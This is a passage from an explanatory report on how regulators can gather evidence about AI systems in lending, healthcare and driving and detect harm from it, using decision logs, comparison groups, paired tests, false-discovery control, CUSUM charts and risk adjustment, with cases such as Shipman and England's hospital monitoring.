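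None of these remedies helps much when harm takes years to appear. In those cases the supervisor needs early signs, such as damp readings inside a wall or missed payments in a loan's first three months. It should also keep some prescriptive rules for known dangers. New Zealand, for example, brought back requirements for treated timber. Compulsory insurance would make sure someone can pay if the firm has closed.

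A general duty is useful here too. The FCA could argue that a lender isn't acting in good faith if it steers qualified people away to improve its figures, even if every figure is within the limit. The Consumer Duty is vague about what counts as good enough, but this makes it harder to game. A supervisor could sensibly have both, with a numerical limit for routine checks and a general duty for firms that find a way around the limit.

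### Whether the law allows a limit on gaps

If a supervisor fines a lender under a standard that no law authorises, the lender can have the fine overturned in court. Limits on gaps between groups are the most open to challenge, because they penalise unequal results without proof that anyone intended to discriminate. In the United States, the usual legal basis for such limits is disparate impact, which the federal government has been abandoning. An April 2025 executive order directed agencies to remove it from guidance, regulation and enforcement, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* recounts. In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination, moved to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

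The biggest change for lenders was a rule the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published on 22 April 2026. It took effect on 21 July and removed disparate impact from the bureau's regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in lending. The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

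The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the CFPB has concluded this phrase doesn't refer to the effects of an action. NCLC, which campaigns for consumers, replies that the regulation had included an "effects test" since 1977 and that the Act's legislative history shows Congress wanted one.

It is unclear whether courts will agree with the bureau, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* predicted that state attorneys general or consumer groups would sue and that the litigation could take years.

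Disparate impact still applies under other laws. The rule leaves the Fair Housing Act and state laws unchanged, as KPMG notes, and California, Massachusetts and New Jersey have strict rules, according to American Banker. In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, so an agency can stop enforcing it but can't repeal it, and workers can still sue. If the lender uses one model for both mortgages and car loans, the same racial gap could therefore be illegal in its mortgages but, on the CFPB's reading, lawful under federal credit law in its car loans.

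A federal supervisor of consumer credit would be unwise to base a gap limit on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act at present. It could still use a gap to trigger an audit for intentional discrimination, if it has the power to collect the data. A limit on wrongful refusals for all applicants doesn't depend on discrimination law, though the supervisor would need authority for it from another statute. State supervisors have more freedom. Lenders have a reason to keep measuring their gaps whatever federal regulators do, because people can bring claims under the Act for up to five years, and by then a court or a new administration may have restored the old reading.

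## Collecting evidence from systems in use

A regulator cannot enforce a limit on wrongful refusals if the lender keeps no record of whom it refused. Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, argue that outcome-based regulation works only if someone can observe the result, trace it to the firm and preferably to its cause, and reverse the harm or compensate for it. With AI, they say, these conditions depend on choices engineers make when building the system, although regulators usually treat them as fixed features of an activity. If the lender's software overwrites each old version of its model and stores only the final decisions, nobody can later work out which version refused an applicant or restore the previous one.

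Juneja and Sane want regulators to make banks build in ways to observe their systems. These include decision logs, limits on the system with a tested way to roll back to the previous version, and what they call probes, such as paired tests and comparisons with the bank's normal approval rates. Banks would also try each update on a few cases first. If a faulty update wrongly refuses 10 per cent of qualified applicants, a lender with 50,000 such applicants would wrongly refuse 5,000 people by releasing it to everyone, but only 100 by trying it on 2 per cent of them first.

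They would keep process rules for harms that are irreversible or that hit many banks at once. These rules would include automatic circuit breakers, caps on what a system may do alone and rehearsed back-up plans. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* recounts how the trading firm Knight Capital accidentally reactivated an old program in 2012 and lost $440 million within 45 minutes. A supervisor reading quarterly results could not have stopped the loss.

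### A debt-collection model with a comparison group

Juneja and Sane's main example is a bank collecting overdue debts. Calls from employees work better than automated texts and calls but cost more. A model selects which accounts employees call, and it keeps retraining itself to bring more accounts back to payment for each rupee spent. A quarterly review might find a fault only after it had affected thousands of borrowers. Juneja and Sane therefore propose that the bank keep a small share of accounts on the old method while the new model handles the rest.

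They give no figures, so these are illustrative. The bank has 20,000 overdue accounts and picks 2,000 at random to stay on the old method.

| | Old method | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowers over 65 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Share called by an employee | 30% | 10% |
| Share who resume payment | 40% | 30% |
| Other borrowers | 1,600 | 14,400 |
| Share called by an employee | 30% | 35% |
| Share who resume payment | 40% | 46% |
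| All borrowers who resume payment | 40% | 42.8% |

Overall, more borrowers resume payment under the new model, even though employees call the same share of them. But the model has moved calls away from older borrowers, whose rate of resuming payment is ten percentage points lower than under the old method. Because the bank chose the new model's accounts at random, it can attribute this drop to the model. A recession would also have lowered the rate among older borrowers on the old method.

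The comparison group has to include enough people from the smallest subgroup that matters. Here the margin of error on the ten-point gap is about five points. If the bank had kept only 1 per cent of accounts on the old method, the comparison group would have included about 40 older borrowers, and the margin would have been about 15 points, too wide to tell the gap from chance.

Juneja and Sane expect the bank to see such a gap as it happens and undo the change the same day. That is realistic for the fall in calls, which appears in the log at once, but the fall in repayments takes weeks to appear. Undoing the change also does nothing for older borrowers who have already gone further into debt. Keeping a comparison group also means that about 96 fewer people resume payment, because the 1,600 other borrowers on the old method do six points worse than they would under the new model. The bank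 should shrink the group once it has its answer, but a model that keeps retraining needs some comparison for as long as it runs.

Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals where AI brings the highest risk of customer harm or regulatory exposure. Debt collection was the most common answer, at 35 per cent, ahead of credit risk and underwriting at 25 per cent. These are opinions, not counts of harm, but the respondents work with the systems.

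### What a decision log needs

Juneja and Sane want the same fields as the decision log defined at the start, plus the customer's group. A usable log also needs a case number, a date and the cut-off in force at the time. If any field is missing, some questions can't be answered.

| Field | What becomes impossible without it |
|---|---|
| Case number and date | Matching a decision to a complaint, or finding when a problem began |
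| Model version and cut-off | Telling whether an update caused the problem, or choosing which version to restore |
| Inputs | Rerunning a decision, or telling a change in the model from a change in who applies |
| Model's output | Telling whether the model or a member of staff made the mistake |
| Human override and final decision | Calculating what customers actually received, or checking whether reviewers ever disagree |
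| Customer's group | Comparing groups |
| Later result | Calculating how often the decisions were wrong |

The override field matters most where a firm relies on human review as a safeguard. Juneja and Sane describe a reviewer who approves a thousand recommendations a day. That leaves under 30 seconds for each in an eight-hour day, so the reviewer can hardly be checking them. A log of how often reviewers disagree with the model and how long they take would expose this.

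Firms need to keep fuller records for language models, because the input includes the firm's instructions and any documents the system looked up, as well as the customer's message. The same input can also produce a different answer the next time, so an examiner can't recover a lost answer by asking again.

A log can have every field and still omit some applicants. The supervisor can check for this with its own paired tests. If it submits 200 test applications and finds only 180 in the lender's log, the log is probably missing about a tenth of applications.

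### Logging and reporting under the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people spot risks and monitor the system, but the article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification. A lender's log could therefore comply without showing an applicant's demographic group or whether a borrower repaid.

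Article 26 requires the organisation that uses a system to monitor it, tell the provider about risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Article 72 requires the provider to collect performance data. *Article 73*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the provider to report serious incidents to the authorities. The law firm Jones Walker puts the deadlines at two to 15 days, depending on severity.

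Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to someone's health, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Illegal discrimination by a loan model could qualify, but a single refusal looks ordinary, so the provider would have to compare many refusals to notice a breach. The Act helps make results observable and traceable, but none of these four articles requires a comparison group, paired tests or a tested way to return to an earlier version. Juneja and Sane consider these just as important as observability and traceability.

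The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July amendment, postponed Articles 12 and 26 along with the other core high-risk duties, so they will apply to the lender from December 2027. It did not postpone the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists those two articles as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. But the rules that define a high-risk system are in the postponed chapter, and the amendment largely exempts systems already on the market. It is unclear how many incident reports the authorities can require before those rules apply.

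### What banks record now

Few banks could supply the evidence that Juneja and Sane want, at least for generative AI. A third of the 44 banks in Risk.net's study keep no logs for their generative models, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. About half keep logs but use them mainly for audits or to investigate failures. Only one, a specialist European lender, said it records and reviews every prompt and output. A bank that stores logs without routinely reviewing them can still use them to explain a failure, but it has to learn of the failure some other way.

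WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls* reports that only one bank in five uses tools to monitor whether human review of generative AI models works. *Model Risk Benchmarking* found that many banks have no documented plan for the failure of a top-tier model.

Shutting a model down is another weak point, though the evidence is weaker than reported. Wolters Kluwer asked respondents in which area of incident response their bank was least prepared. Of these, 38 per cent chose reporting AI failures to regulators and 34 per cent chose protocols for shutting a model down. American Banker added the two figures together and reported that 72 per cent of banks lack one or the other. But the question only asked for the weakest area, so a bank with good shutdown protocols would have counted towards the 34 per cent if its other arrangements were even better.

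The same article gives better reasons for concern. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America executive, doesn't count a switch as a control until the bank has tested it in production. Sultan Meghji, formerly of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, warns that stopping a payments or fraud system with nothing to replace it causes another incident. Meghji would first slow the system, then restrict it, then put people in charge of its decisions, and stop it completely only if that fails. Meghji thinks most firms using AI haven't defined what abnormal behaviour looks like, so they wouldn't know when to intervene.

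### Reports, complaints, paired tests and public records

Firms' reports are the cheapest evidence to collect and can cover every decision, but they leave out whatever the firm doesn't measure or would rather not report. The supervisor may also not know which firms to ask. Nassr and Mueller (2026) note in *Can the finance sector oversee AI innovation while maintaining its rapid progress?* that regulators have limited data on which financial firms use AI.

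Complaints can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure. But people complain only if they suspect a mistake, and some groups complain much more than others. If a model wrongly refuses 100 people in each of two districts, the supervisor might receive 20 complaints from one and two from the other, although the harm is equal. Complaints can also go unreported. Elaine Duffus of Wolters Kluwer asked in American Banker whether an outside debt collector is obliged to tell the bank about complaints, or about changes to the collector's AI-generated messages.

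As a partial remedy, Juneja and Sane suggest that each refusal include the reason for it and what would have had to be different for the applicant to succeed. An applicant who is refused for "three missed payments" but has never missed one would then know they have grounds to complain.

Paired tests don't depend on anyone noticing harm. A supervisor can run them on a model in isolation, or send paired applications to the live service, which also tests the staff and the surrounding software. Suppose it sends a lender 500 pairs of applications that differ only in a name suggesting the applicant's ethnicity. The lender treats both applicants alike in 460 pairs, favours the applicant from one ethnic group in 30 and favours the applicant from the other in 10. Only the 40 unequal pairs help show whether the lender is biased. If it were unbiased, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split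 at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen by chance about once in 450 such tests.

Juneja and Sane expect probes that use paired applications to catch an unfair credit model in a few weeks, whereas waiting for repayment data would take years. These probes can detect unequal treatment of otherwise identical people, but they miss a model that uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, because both applicants in a pair have the same postcode. Invented applicants also have no credit history, so a lender that checks with a credit bureau will reject both of them. The supervisor would need the bureau's help or real volunteers, and legal authority to submit false applications.

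Public records can show results that the firm never sees. A supervisor could link a hospital's scan results to a cancer register to find tumours that the model missed, or link loan refusals to credit files. Linking requires the same identifier on both sides, and official databases often lack consistent identifiers. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 medical device regulators as they stood in May 2025. Most didn't mark which devices use AI. Approvals, adverse events and recalls were usually in separate databases, and the same device could have different names in different countries. Britain's register didn't disclose device names. Ong and colleagues compare using these records to "driving a car in severe fog", in which the driver can avoid a truck but not smaller objects.

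### How well incident reports work for medical devices

The longest record of incident reporting on AI comes from American medical devices, and it is not encouraging. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

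Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for 594 of the reports. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 per cent of reports, but this doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which the four most-reported product types make up 82 per cent. Either way, most devices have no reports. Nobody can rank the devices by safety from these figures, because the database doesn't record how often each device is used, and a manufacturer with many reports may just be more honest about problems.

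The reports are also incomplete. None of the 943 gives the location of the event, and 32 per cent omit the date, compared with 22 per cent for medical devices in general. Two reports are classified as deaths, but in both cases the family gave no reason to think the glucose monitor was involved. Two others, classified as malfunctions, describe a monitoring system that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people, which could easily have killed someone.

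Better forms would fix some of this, but an incident report can't capture an error that appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives each of 100 patients an 80 per cent chance of having a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly wrong, but any one of the 70 healthy patients could have been among the 20 per cent expected to be healthy, so no doctor has a mistake to report. Differences in accuracy between ethnic groups go unreported for the same reason, though a log of the device's decisions and their results would show both problems.

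In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) matched 903 AI devices to FDA reports and to safety notices from 18 European countries. Regulators can use the matched records to check how often a recalled device had any warning on file.

| | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one report or notice | 77 | 21 | 27% |
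| None | 826 | 22 | 3% |

A device with a report or notice was about ten times as likely to have been recalled, so a supervisor should take reports seriously. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices had none, so a supervisor who waited for reports would have missed about half of them. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports may have come after the recall, or lower, because Ren and colleagues searched by manufacturer and device name and may have overlooked some reports.

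Part of the problem is that almost all American device reports come from companies reporting on their own products. Hospitals submit only about 0.5 per cent and voluntary reporters about 0.7 per cent, according to figures for all devices in *National adverse event reporting for medical devices in Israel, 2013–2024*. The EU's Article 73 also relies on providers to report, so it could easily have the same weakness. Crash reports for automated vehicles are better in some respects, because a crash is hard to overlook.

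### Results that never appear or appear too late

A lender's own logs can't show whether the people it refused would have repaid. Juneja and Sane propose checking credit-bureau data to see which of them got a loan elsewhere and whether they repaid it. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 400 of them borrow from someone else, and 20 of those default. That 5 per cent default rate suggests the lender turned away many good borrowers.

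But the other 600 have no result. If none of them would have defaulted, the rate for all 1,000 would be 2 per cent, and if all of them would have, it would be 62 per cent. The 400 are probably better risks than the 600, because another lender approved them. But they may have paid higher interest, which makes default more likely.

The lender could get better evidence by approving a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. This costs money and can hurt borrowers who can't afford the loan, so it makes sense only for small loans and for applicants near the cut-off. In other cases the supervisor has to use a substitute, such as the affordability test described earlier.

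Other results appear late. In a case Babic and colleagues describe, a patient received a negative result from a heart analysis, and doctors discovered the mistake only after the patient developed serious chest pain. Investigators needed records from the time of the original test to establish that an analyst, not the software, had made the error.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs looks short given how long recalls can take. In Ren and colleagues' study, the median recall came 458 days after the device's approval, and a quarter took longer than 1,092 days. Unless another law required longer storage, a hospital could have lawfully deleted its early logs long before the recall. The software may also have changed by then. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites an analysis in which 45 per cent of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates. If a model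 changes every quarter and its errors take 18 months to surface, the firm will have updated it six times before anyone can measure how faulty the original version was.

### Privacy, group data and small firms

Keeping logs for years makes it easier to trace delayed harm, but it also means more data can be stolen. A hospital chatbot's log, for example, contains patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The hospital can replace names with codes and store the key separately, but a date of birth and a postcode often identify a person anyway. A reasonable compromise is to keep a short record of every decision for several years, including the model version and result, and to keep the full text only for complaints and a random sample.

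Comparisons between groups need data that many firms don't hold, even though Article 4a of the AI Act now lets them use sensitive data to look for bias under strict conditions. Where a firm can't ask people which group they belong to, an examiner can infer it from names and addresses, but labelling mistakes make gaps between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the method labels 80 per cent of each correctly, a true gap of ten percentage points appears as six.

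Small firms pay more for each decision they log. If a logging system costs €50,000 a year (an illustrative figure), a lender with 500,000 applications pays 10 cents for each, while one with 1,000 pays €50. The small lender also gets weaker evidence for its money. If a reviewer checks 40 qualified applicants and finds no wrongful refusals, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be about 7 per cent.

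The EU's amendment lets all small and medium-sized providers use a simplified quality management system, previously available only to the smallest. That reduces paperwork but doesn't produce evidence. It would help more if the companies that sell models built the log into their software, in a common format set by the supervisor. Juneja and Sane suggest that regulators consider a minimum common standard of this kind. The supervisor could then pool results from small lenders that rent the same model and detect faults that each lender has too few applicants to find alone.

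## Finding harmful systems among thousands

Suppose the organisations in the illustrative case now send the supervisor their results every month. Of the 5,000 deployments, 50 are harmful, meaning they break the outcome standard, and nobody knows which 50. In any month, chance will make some of the harmful deployments look good and some of the others look bad. The supervisor needs a rule for deciding which results to act on, and any rule will miss some harmful deployments and raise some false alarms.

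### How many decisions it takes to see a gap

Suppose a lender's true approval rates are 50 per cent for one group and 45 per cent for another. A common choice is a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the two rates are equal, counting gaps in either direction, and detects the real gap 80 per cent of the time. The number of applicants it needs from each group is

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

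where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the approval rates and 7.85 follows from the choice of 5 and 80 per cent. Here *n* is about 1,560. Because the formula squares the gap, a gap half as large takes about four times as many people. The lender would need about 6,270 applicants per group to reveal a gap of 2.5 points, but only 385 for a gap of ten points.

A large bank might receive 1,560 applications from each group in a week. An employer that screens 100 people from each group a year would need more than 15 years to screen that many. In any one year, the test would have about an 11 per cent chance of detecting a five-point gap at that employer, and it would reliably detect only gaps of about 20 points. Discrimination in small deployments can therefore go undetected, and a supervisor who ranked firms by their test results would wrongly conclude that small firms discriminate less.

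The lender needs even more applicants when the groups differ in size. If one group makes up a tenth of applicants, the lender needs about 860 people from that group and 7,800 from the other, nearly three times the total needed with equal groups. If 20 small employers rent the same tool and each has 100 applicants per group, their pooled results would be enough to show a shared five-point gap.

In a very large deployment, with 100,000 applicants per group, the test will usually detect a gap of 0.6 points, which may be too small to matter. The supervisor should therefore test whether the gap exceeds the permitted limit instead of whether it exceeds zero.

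Even with plenty of data, a harmful system can go unnoticed if nobody compares how it treats different groups. Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple formula to flag students who might be claiming improperly. It gave higher risk scores to vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents. These rules disproportionately affected students with a non-European migration background. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agency scored more than 350,000 students and that the unequal treatment went unnoticed for over ten years. A gap in a sample that large would have been easy to detect.

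### Harm too rare to have happened yet

Some harms are so serious that the supervisor hopes to see none. If each case has a chance *p* of causing harm, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, so if the supervisor sees no harm in *n* cases, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

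This rule gives the limit of 0.1 per cent stated earlier for 3,000 cases without a serious error. It assumes that the cases are independent, so 3,000 chatbot replies to the same 50 patients would be weaker evidence than replies to 3,000 different people.

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same reasoning to automated vehicles. American traffic then caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 8.8 billion miles, because an estimate that precise requires data on nearly 100 deaths.

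Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, had driven about 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel by September 2025, and its total is now much higher. At the death rate RAND used, human drivers would average about 1.4 deaths over 127 million miles, and about a quarter of the time they would have none. So even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, that would have been weak evidence that its death rate was lower than human drivers'.

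Injuries are much more common than deaths, so evidence about them builds up sooner. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo reported in 2025 that over 56.7 million miles the company's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on similar roads. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, although it depends on how well the company chose its human comparison. It also doesn't establish that the cars have fewer fatal crashes, because their mix of minor and fatal crashes could differ from that of human drivers.

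The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has collected crash reports from companies since 2021. The June 2025 version of its order required companies to report the most serious crashes, including any with a death, within five days, and many lesser ones monthly. The order didn't require them to report miles driven, so these reports have the same weakness as those on medical devices. A supervisor can't calculate a crash rate without getting the mileage elsewhere.

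### Running 5,000 tests a month

Suppose the supervisor tests every deployment each month, using a test that detects 80 per cent of harmful deployments and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of those that meet the standard. In the first month, the supervisor finds 40 of the 50 harmful deployments but also gets about 50 false alarms from the other 4,950. More than half the alarms are false, despite the test's low false-alarm rate.

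In the second month, ten harmful deployments remain if the first 40 have been corrected and no new harm has begun. The test finds about eight of them and raises another 50 or so false alarms, so the share of signals that are real falls to about one in seven. Over a year, the supervisor would have nearly 600 false alarms to deal with.

A stricter test raises fewer false alarms but misses more harm. The table shows the first month of the illustrative case, assuming all the harmful deployments stand out equally.

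| False-alarm rate of each test | Harmful deployments found | Harmful deployments missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 47 | 3 | 248 |
| 1% | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 27 | 23 | 5 |
| 0.05% | 23 | 27 | 2 or 3 |
| 0.001% | 7 | 43 | Usually none |

The last row uses the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable risk of any false alarm, here 5 per cent, by the number of tests. It suits a supervisor testing five deployments, but with 5,000 it leaves most of the harm undetected.

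A less drastic method is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of signals that are false. For each deployment, the supervisor calculates a p-value, the chance that a deployment exactly at the standard would have figures at least as bad. To hold the false discovery rate to 10 per cent, the supervisor compares the smallest p-value with 0.1 ÷ 5,000, the second smallest with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. It then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and treats that deployment, and every deployment with a smaller p-value, as a signal.

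In the illustrative case this gives about 25 signals, of which two or three are false, as in the row for 0.05 per cent. But it misses 27 harmful deployments, compared with ten under the 1 per cent test. Which is better depends on what the supervisor does after a signal. The 50 false alarms under the 1 per cent test are tolerable if the supervisor only asks firms for an explanation, but not if it publishes their names.

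The company HealthGrades rated American hospitals without such control. It gave its lowest grade to about 10 to 15 per cent of them, using a limit that about 5 per cent would fail by chance. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, calculate that between a third and a half of the hospitals it singled out, for good or bad performance, were probably false positives.

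Searching for affected groups multiplies the number of tests again. If the supervisor compares 20 groups in each of 5,000 deployments, it runs 100,000 tests, and a 1 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 1,000 false alarms. Holstege and colleagues had this problem with a tool that looks for unfairly treated groups without data on ethnicity. The tool repeatedly splits people into clusters by their other characteristics and picks the cluster whose treatment differs most, so the difference it finds is partly a result of that selection. They therefore find the clusters in one part of the data, test them in another, and apply the Bonferroni correction. In the Dutch student data, the worst-treated cluster had many vocational students living near their parents, which matched what an earlier audit had found using data on migration background.

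### Comparing organisations that serve different people

Even a real difference between two organisations may come from the people they serve. Suppose two hospitals each treat 1,000 emergency patients and use AI to decide which ones a doctor sees first. Suppose also that 1 per cent of low-risk patients and 10 per cent of high-risk patients would normally die.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
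| Low-risk patients | 900 | 500 |
| High-risk patients | 100 | 500 |
| Expected deaths | 19 | 55 |
| Actual deaths | 30 | 50 |
| Death rate | 3% | 5% |
| Actual deaths ÷ expected deaths | 1.58 | 0.91 |

Hospital B has the higher death rate, but it has fewer deaths than expected given how ill its patients are, so the supervisor should look at hospital A first. Comparing actual outcomes with expected ones in this way is called *risk adjustment*, and it also works for a lender whose applicants have low incomes or a vehicle fleet that drives mostly at night.

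The supervisor has to be careful about what it adjusts for. If hospital A used the AI system's own urgency scores to measure how ill its patients were, the system's mistakes would become part of the expected figure, which would partly hide them. If a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity, adjusting for postcode would make the discrimination disappear from the statistics.

Adjustment is also never complete, because nobody records everything that affects the result. Hospitals' figures therefore vary by more than chance would explain, which statisticians call *overdispersion*. Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate this extra variation from the data and add it to the margin of error. They first move the most extreme hospitals' figures closer to the rest, so that bad hospitals don't inflate the estimate. Chance alone would give hospital A at least 30 deaths only about 1 per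 cent of the time. If hospitals' ratios of actual to expected deaths also vary by roughly 20 per cent for unrecorded reasons, that probability rises to about 5 per cent, and the evidence against hospital A is much weaker.

The wider margin protects blameless hospitals, but it can also hide bad care if bad care is common, because the method counts the differences bad care causes as normal variation too. Comparing hospitals with the average also can't reveal a fault that an upstream model has spread to all of them at once. The supervisor needs a fixed limit or results from before the model was introduced to detect such a fault.

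### Charts that add up evidence

A monthly test that starts afresh each time wastes information, because a deployment can be slightly bad every month without ever failing. A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, keeps a running score instead. *Debate*, a paper on methods for monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for a version with risk adjustment:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + points for the latest case)

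The points depend on the outcome and on how likely harm was beforehand. Suppose the chart is designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death. The score rises by 0.64 when a patient with a 5 per cent risk dies and falls by 0.05 when such a patient survives. The death of a patient with a 50 per cent risk adds only 0.29, because it is less surprising. An alarm sounds when the score crosses a threshold, such as 3.

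The score can't fall below zero, so a hospital's good years can't hide a later decline. If a lender's model worked well until a faulty update in June, its score would start rising from near zero rather than from a large negative number. But the supervisor checks the chart after every case, so even a good hospital will eventually cross the threshold by chance. A higher threshold postpones the false alarm but also delays the detection of real harm.

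England has monitored its hospitals this way since 2007. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College London that checks 122 diagnoses and procedures every month and sends an alert to any hospital group with unusually high mortality. The national regulator ran a second system that covered about 1,200 patient groups at each of 160 hospital groups, which could require around 200,000 charts. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that holding false signals below 10 per cent usually led to a threshold near 0.1 per cent. They fixed the threshold at that level because one that changes with other hospitals' data is hard to justify to the public.

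This produced only about 30 alerts a quarter, few enough for staff to read. They first checked whether a hospital's record-keeping or its mix of patients explained the alert. In the year from August 2007, the regulator pursued 42 of 85 alerts with the hospitals concerned. In 2009–10, about 30 per cent of the alerts it handled led to an improvement plan.

Mid Staffordshire, a hospital group in the English Midlands, set off alerts on both systems from mid-2007. Its managers repeatedly blamed the alerts on the way the group coded its records, and it took months for anyone to stop accepting that explanation. The regulator began an investigation in March 2008 and confirmed that the alerts were right, finding sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients.

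### Harold Shipman and the other eleven doctors

The best-known test of such charts involves Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who killed patients, mostly elderly women, from 1975 until 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed and 45 probable victims. The police caught Shipman because of a badly forged will, and the inquiry wanted to know whether anyone could have used statistics to catch him sooner.

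Spiegelhalter and Best (2004), in *Shipman's statistical legacy*, report that a CUSUM chart could in theory have raised an alarm at the end of 1985, some 13 years before Harold Shipman's arrest. But Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, found that the alarm could have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors used for comparison. Most of the victims died between those two dates. In practice, nobody was collecting death rates for individual doctors.

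A team at Imperial College then tried the method on 1,009 family doctors, using deaths from 1993 to 1999. Death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors even after adjustment for patients' ages, and the records had little else about how ill the patients were. The team therefore allowed for overdispersion and chose thresholds that took account of the number of doctors. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the threshold.

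The other 11 had many patients in care homes for the elderly, which probably explained their high death rates. According to evidence published by the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later British inquiry into deaths of babies at a hospital, the signal by itself would have shown only an unusual death rate, not that Shipman was a murderer. Investigators would then have looked for an innocent explanation and failed to find one.

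England and Wales had about 27,000 family doctors. If monitoring had flagged innocent doctors at the same rate everywhere, it would have flagged nearly 300. Spiegelhalter and Best thought monitoring was feasible with good data, but only as a screening tool, with a cautious investigation in several stages after each signal. A supervisor of AI systems should treat signals the same way. A hospital's AI system may seem to miss many cancers only because the hospital treats the hardest cases, and a few phone calls could establish that before anyone begins a four-week audit.

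Monitoring works less well when the records combine good and bad performance. While the inquiry was considering its recommendations, Britain was planning to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors, which would mix one doctor's patients with those of several colleagues.

### Whether risk scores find bad hospitals

A supervisor can also use its data to predict which organisations are failing and inspect those first. England's hospital regulator has tried this more than once, under two names, and researchers have compared its predictions with what inspectors found.

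The first attempt did fairly well. Each hospital group declared whether it met a set of national standards, and the regulator checked the declarations against other data. It inspected the 10 per cent of groups that looked most likely to have hidden a failure, plus a random sample of the others. In 2006 inspectors overturned 26 per cent of the declarations they checked in the high-risk groups and 13 per cent in the random sample, according to Spiegelhalter and colleagues. Targeting thus doubled the success rate, which the regulator could tell only because it had also inspected at random.

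Its successor, the Care Quality Commission, introduced a simpler system called Intelligent Monitoring in 2013. It scored each hospital group on about 150 indicators, such as death rates, waiting times and staff surveys, and added up the scores with equal weight. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections.

| Risk score before inspection | Inspectors found good care | Inspectors found poor care | Share with poor care |
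|---|---|---|---|
| High | 11 | 39 | 78% |
| Low | 10 | 43 | 81% |

Hospitals scored as low-risk were slightly more likely to provide poor care. The scores were right 47.6 per cent of the time, whereas predicting poor care at every hospital would have been right about 80 per cent of the time. The scores were somewhat better at identifying the worst hospitals, since 22 per cent of hospitals in the top risk band received the lowest rating, "Inadequate", compared with 9 per cent of the rest. But that band contained only six of the 13 hospitals rated Inadequate.

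Reweighting the indicators did not make them good predictors of ratings. In *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to choose the weights from the first half of the inspections. The model reproduced all of those ratings but got only 24 per cent right in the second half, about one percentage point better than chance. With dozens of indicators and few hospitals, it fitted the first half without finding a pattern that held in the second. They also tried machine learning and found no useful model.

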